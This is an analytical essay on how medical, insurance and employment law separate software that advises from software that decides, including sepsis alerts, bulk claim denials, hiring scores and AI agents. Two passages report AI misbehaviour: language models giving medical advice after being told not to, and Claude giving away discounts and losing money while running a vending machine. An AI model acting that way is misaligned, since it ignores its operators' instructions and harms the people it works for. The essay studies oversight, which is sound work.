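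Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that this threshold is within Epic's recommended range. The published counts imply this breakdown.

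| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Clinicians often recognized sepsis before the model did. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly.

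Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, traced the gap to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score. An alert that depends on the doctor's own suspicion adds little independent evidence. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, and he called for more regulatory oversight.

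Michigan's result was not a fluke, though the model did better at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These figures measure only the model's accuracy. The pass-through rate is unknown, since nobody counted the patients who were treated late because a clinician was waiting for an alert.

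Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA review. When Epic released it, the agency's policy on decision support was still a draft. Under the 2022 guidance, sepsis alerts counted as medical devices, and they still do under the 2026 guidance because they support urgent decisions.

Hospitals kept using the model after the 2022 guidance. Epic released a second version that year, with a stricter definition of sepsis and the option to tune the model on each hospital's own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

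The second version is clearly better. Across 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But at a threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

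The investigators wanted to run both versions without alerting staff, because alerts could influence the treatment they were measuring. They could not, because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. Software that a hospital cannot switch off for a test has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests, even if a clinician reads every alert.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Software that decides whether an insurer pays for a test is not a medical device, since it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. Many US states instead protect patients by requiring a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is supposed to catch wrong denials, much as a clinician is supposed to catch wrong recommendations from exempt decision-support software.

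In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a claims review system at Cigna, which covers or administers plans for 18 million people. PxDx checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these in batches without opening patient files. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

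Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to see how the patient could have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people who are wrongly denied are no more likely to appeal than others, at least 95% of wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

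Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded claims, and that its reviews never deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. In its court filings, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm. PxDx is much simpler than a language model, but a lookup table's output can lead to action as directly as any AI system's if the person who signs it adds no judgment of their own.

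The records do not show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it only identified claims the company had a right to deny.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". Cigna answers that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Even on Cigna's account, the doctors saw mostly what the software had already compared, so they would have had trouble spotting a patient whose history justified an unusual test.

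Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits in March 2025. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had competed unfairly. By 24 August 2026, no court had ruled on the merits, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. That day the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status on 29 October. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

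### The nH Predict lawsuit

The case against UnitedHealth concerns older patients who need nursing care after leaving hospital. A denial during a stay can end the care, so an error may do more harm than an unpaid bill for a blood test. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise". A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, said the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

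Social media posts about the case often give the tool an error rate of 90%, a figure no court has tested. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that such posts present an old story as breaking news. An October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), provides better evidence. According to the report, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't establish that the tool caused the denials or that they were wrong.

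The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court has to establish whether they did. Device regulators accept this kind of declaration as the basis for classifying a product, but here it is part of a contract, and a judge can order the company to produce evidence about what happened.

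In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board had found. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code. That seems sensible, because whether a tool decides or advises depends more on its users' targets and workload than on its code.

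On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). Nearly three years after the complaint, no court had decided whether doctors or software made the decisions.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may do so. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate.

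California law already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that older rule. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" software output would also struggle to comply with that state's existing law. PxDx had operated for more than a decade despite these laws.

SB 1120 goes further by requiring the professional to consider specific things, including the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file cannot have considered these things. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

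The law does less to stop a doctor from spending only 20 seconds on each file. Its provisions on health plans set no minimum review time or caseload limit, and don't require insurers to test whether reviewers catch errors. Insurers must make most decisions about future or current care within five business days, and urgent ones within 72 hours, so the only explicit pressure on timing is to go faster. Arizona's 2025 law is stricter on paper because it requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgement on each denial, but it is hard to verify from a signature that the judgement was independent.

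California's regulators have the power to check. They can inspect the software, must examine compliance in periodic surveys of each plan, and can impose penalties. Insurers must also periodically review the software's "performance, use, and outcomes". A regulator could ask for review times and the share of software-flagged claims that doctors approve, but the law does not require insurers to report either.

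SB 1120 improves on the medical scale by restricting software only when it works against the patient, so an insurer can still approve claims automatically. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, but a wrong denial can leave a patient without care. The same degree of autonomy can therefore deserve different rules depending on whether the software is approving or denying a claim.

State laws may not apply to the nH Predict case, which involves Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. The judge held that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

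### Language models told not to advise

The makers of the sepsis model and PxDx each chose the one kind of output their software produces, whereas a general language model can write a poem or suggest a drug dose. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two popular models would give the kind of advice that makes software a medical device under the FDA's criteria. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for decision support.

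Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that both models readily gave such advice across a range of scenarios, even when the investigators told them not to. They gave it most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA's exemption does not cover software for such urgent decisions.

The experiment examined what the models produced, not what clinicians did with it, so it yields no pass-through rate. Newer models may also follow such instructions better. But it shows a weakness in declared purposes that the medical scale did not account for. A "for reference only" label can fail because users ignore it or, with a language model, because the output itself does not fit the label.

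Developers have also been dropping the warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' outputs in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, is an unregulated medical device, and that the FDA should look past its stated purpose because its real intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care.

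### Why makers gain by declaring less influence

A developer's legal costs depend on how much influence it says its product has over decisions, but its sales depend largely on the product's actual influence. Customers buy advisory software to save time, cut spending or catch what their staff miss, and it can't do any of that if everyone ignores it. A developer therefore does best financially by declaring that a professional makes the decision while selling a product that leaves the professional with little to do. This can happen without anyone lying, since a developer may sincerely intend careful review and its customer may then not pay for the hours it takes.

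Cigna's figures show how strong the financial incentive to skip human review can be. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with screening by a nurse and review by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, the new denials would have cost more than they saved. Cigna added the test, a change that made financial sense only if the doctors did almost no reviewing.

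Cigna built and used PxDx itself, so it did not have to persuade a device regulator. There is no public evidence that Epic described its model in a particular way to avoid FDA oversight. The incentive is clear, but no one knows how often it changes what manufacturers declare.

The gap between declared and actual use persists because no regulator routinely compares the two after sale. Independent researchers published the first large multi-hospital test of the second version of Epic's software more than three years after its release. Cigna had data on use because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, but the public learned of this from journalists.

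### The cost of stricter rules

Tighter regulation could also keep useful tools from clinicians. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. When the second version of Epic's model was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system. Nobody has yet shown that these alerts save lives. But if the FDA had taken two years to review the update, hundreds of hospitals might have used the worse model for that time.

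Device review might not have caught the original model's faults either. Only three of 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list had been tested for whether they improve patients' health, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. Because the accuracy of Epic's model varies so much between hospitals, a good result at one hospital before sale would be weak evidence of its accuracy at another.

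The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes limiting extra post-sale monitoring to AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could do meaningful harm. This would exempt many harmless products, but it might also exempt some harmful ones. The original sepsis model was a fixed formula and PxDx was a list. Both were predictable, in that the same inputs always gave the same output, but they caused problems because they were a poor fit for the patients and the people using them.

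Insurers can make a similar argument about cost. Muney said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. That is a fair objection to fully reviewing every claim, but a much weaker one to checking a random sample. Independent doctors could have spent five minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen PxDx denials and estimated the share that a proper review would reverse to within about three percentage points. This would have taken 83 hours, less time than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing all 300,000.

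## Laws outside medicine that depend on human involvement

Laws on credit and hiring raise the same question as the insurance lawsuits about how to establish whether a person or a program made a decision. Six such laws in Europe and the United States distinguish the two differently. A hypothetical hiring system makes the laws easier to compare.

An employer receives 1,000 applications. A vendor's software gives each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100 and recommends interviewing the top 100. The vendor's contract states that recruiters make every decision. Suppose that 45 of the 900 people it recommends rejecting, or 5%, should have had an interview. The employer could use the software in three ways:

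- Automatic rejection: the 900 receive an email, and no recruiter sees their applications.
- Unread approval: a recruiter approves the list of 900 without opening an application.
- Full reading: a recruiter spends two minutes on each of the 900 applications, considers the score and can overrule it.

Full reading takes the recruiter 30 hours, while approving without reading takes a few minutes. In the first two arrangements, all 45 people lose their interview, so the pass-through rate, *p*, is 1. With full reading, *p* depends on how many of the 45 mistakes the recruiter notices.

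### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method but kept the weighting secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

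The court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The calculation was plainly automated, and the judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a computed probability. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low. The rule therefore applies to the agency when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would escape the duty to explain it, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

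Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

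As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, a factual finding about lenders turned the score into a decision. SCHUFA's description of its own role did not protect it. By the same reasoning, the hiring vendor may be making decisions if employers reject almost everyone it scores low, whatever its contract says. But the vendor's duties then depend on how its customers behave. The same score could be a decision at one employer and only information at another, and the vendor cannot know which when it releases the software.

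The judgment also measures reliance by how often people follow a score, not by how many errors they catch. A recruiter who caught all 45 mistakes and made none of her own would still follow 95% of the recommended rejections, while one who read nothing would follow 100%. A court could say that both follow the software in almost all cases, although *p* is 0 for the first recruiter and 1 for the second. The more accurate the software is, the less a court can learn about the reviewer from a high rate of agreement.

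Companies first judge whether Article 22 applies to them, and regulators and courts may get involved only after a complaint. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, and the court ruled in December 2023. The cheapest way for a company to stay outside Article 22 is to have a recruiter consider other information and overturn enough recommendations to show that the score doesn't determine the outcome. Overturning a few at random would produce similar statistics without helping the right people.

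The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. A draft compromise among member states dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The package was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

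The EU's AI Act first classifies systems by purpose, treating those intended for listed sensitive uses, such as evaluating job candidates, as high-risk. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment.

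Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the last condition is close to a test of causal directness. Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Software that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim can be preparatory, but software that recommends what to do with the claim cannot.

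Under the draft, however, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission reasons that a system's class depends on its intended purpose and area of use, which human involvement cannot change. US device law, by contrast, counts a professional's ability to review the advice towards an exemption.

The hiring score cannot be exempted, because the Act exempts no system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. One of the Commission's examples is a ranking tool whose recommendations recruiters can override. It is high-risk because the rankings are still a "primary input" to the decision. The hiring score is therefore high-risk in all three ways of using it.

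Before sale, the provider makes the first judgement about whether its system is exempt. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The database gives national authorities a list of claims to check, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but legislators refused.

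A vendor can most easily stay out of the high-risk category by selling software that does less. Tools that convert CVs to a common format can fall outside it, as can tools that write a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. A tool that chooses the qualifications itself and then evaluates CVs against them is high-risk. Splitting such a tool into small modules doesn't change this, because under the draft, modules that jointly influence a decision count as one system.

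This is still a test of declared design, since the provider defines the intended purpose. But a regulator can much more easily check whether a program produces scores than whether a recruiter thinks about them. The disadvantage is that an employer who pays for 30 hours of reading is regulated as strictly as one who reads nothing.

Directness matters more when the Commission considers adding uses to the list, because it must take into account how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily anyone can reverse the outcome.

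### The duty to design for oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is not always enough, since faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained on AI's errors. The Act also requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, so an employer can learn something about the error rate, *e*. It does not require anyone to measure or declare *p*.

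The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less when both reviewers make the same mistake, as two people looking at the same misleading pair of pictures often will. If each reviewer would confirm half of the false matches, a quarter would get through when their mistakes were independent, and half, the same as with one reviewer, when their mistakes always coincided.

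None of these high-risk duties yet applies to hiring software. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline for the final version. The Commission promised the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

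### What the reviewer does: California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy rules cover automated decision-making technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a tool does this if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

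1. She knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The second condition is the most useful because it concerns what the reviewer does. An expert recruiter with full authority still fails it if she approves 900 rejections without reading them. If she reads each one in full, the rules do not apply to her employer. The CPPA, the state's privacy agency, confirmed in its replies to comments that the definition includes any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, so even a simple keyword filter can count.

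Earlier drafts covered more systems. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes a 2023 version that covered systems facilitating human decisions "in whole or in part", and a later one that covered tools serving as a "key factor" in them. The 2023 version would have covered the hiring score even with full reading, and the later one might have. The agency narrowed the definition again in May 2025 after broad criticism.

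Businesses that use covered technology must notify people, explain how they used it and, in some contexts, let people opt out or appeal. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* reports that the rules have final approval and that businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business avoids all these duties if it has enough human involvement, as the National Law Review notes. The business first decides whether its reviewers meet the three conditions, and the agency can challenge that decision. Like California's law on insurance denials, the rules set no minimum reading time. An employer could cut the 30 hours to five and still claim that its recruiter had reviewed and analysed every application.

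The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, so relying heavily on the score counts against the employer. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A recruiter who only handles complaints from rejected applicants does not meet this standard.

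British employers first judge their own arrangements, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can then review. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls tools that screen CVs or rank candidates a "textbook example" of automated decision-making. The firm says many employers seem not to realise that their tools count. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

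The easiest way for an employer to avoid the British rules on automated decisions is much the same as in California, but the employer gains less by doing so. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change in the law as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer that admits to rejecting applicants automatically can usually continue if it informs them and lets them contest the result before a person. It therefore has less reason to invent a human reviewer than it would under a prohibition. The drawback is that more people may face fully automated decisions.

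Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on its guidance. It planned to publish a final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

### How much the software counts: Colorado and New York City

Colorado's test depends more on how much the software influences a decision than on what the human reviewer does. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes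 Effect* (2026) lists employment among the areas the law covers and recommendations among the relevant outputs. In the National Law Review's summary, material influence means that the tool plays a meaningful role.

The law may therefore still cover a hiring score even when the recruiter is careful. If she reads every application but lets a low score sway her in close cases, the score probably still has a meaningful role. Here too, the employer makes the first judgement, and its easiest argument is that the score was a minor factor. It could support this by having recruiters choose their shortlist before they see any scores, but the software would then save little time.

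The duties above the threshold are lighter than in Colorado's 2024 law. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The disclosure duties also cover adverse outcomes, such as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay it.

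New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. Employers using such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

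A criterion's influence on the total depends on how much its values vary as well as on its weight. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the recruiter's rating 60%, so the tool falls outside the law. The recruiter is in a hurry and rates everyone between 70 and 80. An applicant with a score of 90 and the lowest rating, 70, gets 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78. Another with a score of 50 and the highest rating, 80, gets 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The rating can change the total by only 6 points, while the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, can change it by 40. An employer can therefore avoid the law just by adjusting the weights, even if the software's score still has more influence on the total than the recruiter's rating.

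The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can rarely check. An employer that publishes no audit may have no such tool, have one below the threshold, or be breaking the law. According to a New York State Comptroller statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

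In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. These were only potential violations, but the gap suggests that the department usually left employers' own judgements unchallenged.

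The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. The hiring law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the audit's findings to employers.

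### One hiring score under six laws

All six laws cover automatic rejection, though the AI Act's duties and some of the American duties have not yet taken effect. The table shows how the laws' tests apply to the other two arrangements.

| Law | What the answer depends on | Unread approval | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | How strongly the employer relies on the score in practice | Covered | Probably not covered, if the recruiter often departs from the score |
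| EU AI Act | The software's declared purpose and functions | Covered | Covered |
| California | What the reviewer knows, does and may change | Covered | Not covered |
| United Kingdom | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Whether the score materially influences the decision | Covered | Covered, if the score plays a meaningful role |
| New York City | The weight of the score among the criteria | Covered | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter |

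As written, the laws differ only in how they treat a recruiter who reads the recommendations carefully. None of them accepts a signature alone as human involvement, which is an improvement on medical rules that rely on the manufacturer's declaration. In practice, the laws may also differ in how they treat a recruiter who approves without reading, because the employer's records could look the same in both cases, showing that a recruiter received 900 recommendations and approved nearly all of them. Employers have a reason to describe unread approval as full reading under the GDPR and the California and British rules, but not under the AI Act, where the system's class is the same either way.

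A test of actual reliance therefore needs evidence of what reviewers do, and these laws mostly leave the employer to produce it. Review times would reveal the recruiter who approved 900 rejections in three minutes, but not one who opened every file and agreed with the score out of habit. To detect that habit, the employer would have to insert wrong scores and check whether reviewers catch them, as the experimenters did with clinicians. None of the six tests expressly requires this.

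Where the laws apply, they also differ in how they could help the 45 people. The AI Act's testing and accuracy requirements could reduce the number of mistakes before the software goes on sale. New York City's bias audit compares results between groups such as men and women, so it could miss all 45 if the mistakes were spread evenly across the groups. The European and British rights to contest a decision help only after the decision is made, and only if people use them. If rejected applicants contested decisions as rarely as Cigna expected patients to appeal, about two of the 45 would have their rejections reviewed.

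## Applying the scale to AI agents

The hiring software produced a score, and a person or another system rejected applicants. A recruiter could instead ask an AI agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent would collect the 1,000 applications, score them, send 900 rejections and book 100 interviews. The medical scale classes a product by how people use its output, but much of this agent's output is already an action.

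### How an output becomes an action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates a model's output from an agent's decision and an agent's action. With a scoring tool, a person makes the decision and takes the action. With an agent, a language model writes a line of text, such as a command to email a rejection to applicant 412, and the program around the model passes the command to a mail server, which sends the email. Nobody reads the command first unless someone has set the program to pause.

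The user's settings can determine whether the agent pauses before acting. In the morning, the recruiter has it list the weakest applications, and she decides whom to reject. In the afternoon, she sets it to send rejections automatically. The product has gone from informing to acting, although its vendor has changed neither the software nor its declared purpose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. In one of the paper's designs, the user chooses which actions need approval.

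A regulator could class an agent by the setting that lets it act most directly, much as the IMDRF's 2014 framework assigns a product the highest category that any of its conditions would give it. Nearly every agent would then rank at the top of the scale, including one whose owner never lets it send anything. Classing agents by their default setting would be less strict, but vendors could then ship agents that ask permission by default and leave customers to turn the requests off.

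Many of an agent's outputs also go to other software. The hiring agent extracts the applicant's years of experience from each CV and passes the number to a scoring program. If it reads 12 years as 2, the applicant may be ruled out before anyone has seen the number. A recruiter who approves the final list sees a low score with no sign of the mistake that caused it.

The approver may be software. Feng and colleagues count an AI that requests another agent's services as a user. An AI approver adds no human decision, so it doesn't make the system less direct, but it can still lower the pass-through rate, *p*, if it catches errors. A second program that stops half the wrong rejections helps applicants more than a recruiter who stops none, though only the recruiter lowers the system's position on a scale of causal directness.

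Some actions take effect long after a person has reviewed them. Suppose the recruiter is hiring drivers and approves a mail filter, written by the agent, that rejects anyone without a driving licence. If the filter is still running when the firm later advertises an office job, it will reject applicants under a rule she reviewed only for drivers. She is in the same position as the patient who agreed to use an insulin pump before it calculated the wrong dose.

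### One approval, many steps

A standing permission is approval given once that lets an agent take many later actions without asking. Suppose that filling the vacancy takes 20 steps, that the agent has a 1% chance of error at each, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. To bring that down to 1%, the agent would have to be wrong only about once in 2,000 steps.

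Reviewing each step changes the result. With error rate *e*, pass-through rate *p* and *n* steps, the chance that at least one error becomes an action is

1 − (1 − *e* × *p*)ⁿ

| What the recruiter does | *p* | Chance of at least one wrong action in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the task once, at the start | 1 | 18% |
| Reviews every step and stops one error in ten | 0.9 | 17% |
| Reviews every step and stops nine errors in ten | 0.1 | 2% |

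Careful review at every step works well in this example, but it requires 20 reviews per task. As *Regulating AI Agents* points out, oversight can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent. Reviewing the plan at the start takes much less work, but it can catch only errors in the plan.

Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that misunderstands the job description at step 2 will probably repeat the mistake for every applicant. If errors always came together, only 1% of tasks would go wrong, but every step in those tasks would be wrong. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, and some mistakes do no harm. The 18% therefore illustrates how small risks add up, and the figure for a particular agent has to come from testing it on whole tasks. Researchers have done little of this testing in medicine. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026)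 reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasised task-level measures such as accuracy, and that the studies assessed the reliability of the process less consistently.

Checking every step can still miss a bad overall result. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it gave steep discounts to people who asked and lost money over the month. A manager might have approved any one of those discounts. A later version, with a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

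### Two scales of autonomy

The IMDRF's four degrees of autonomy depend on whether an output needs a user's approval. Feng and colleagues instead define five levels by the user's role in a task. The table applies their levels to the hiring agent and gives the nearest IMDRF degree.

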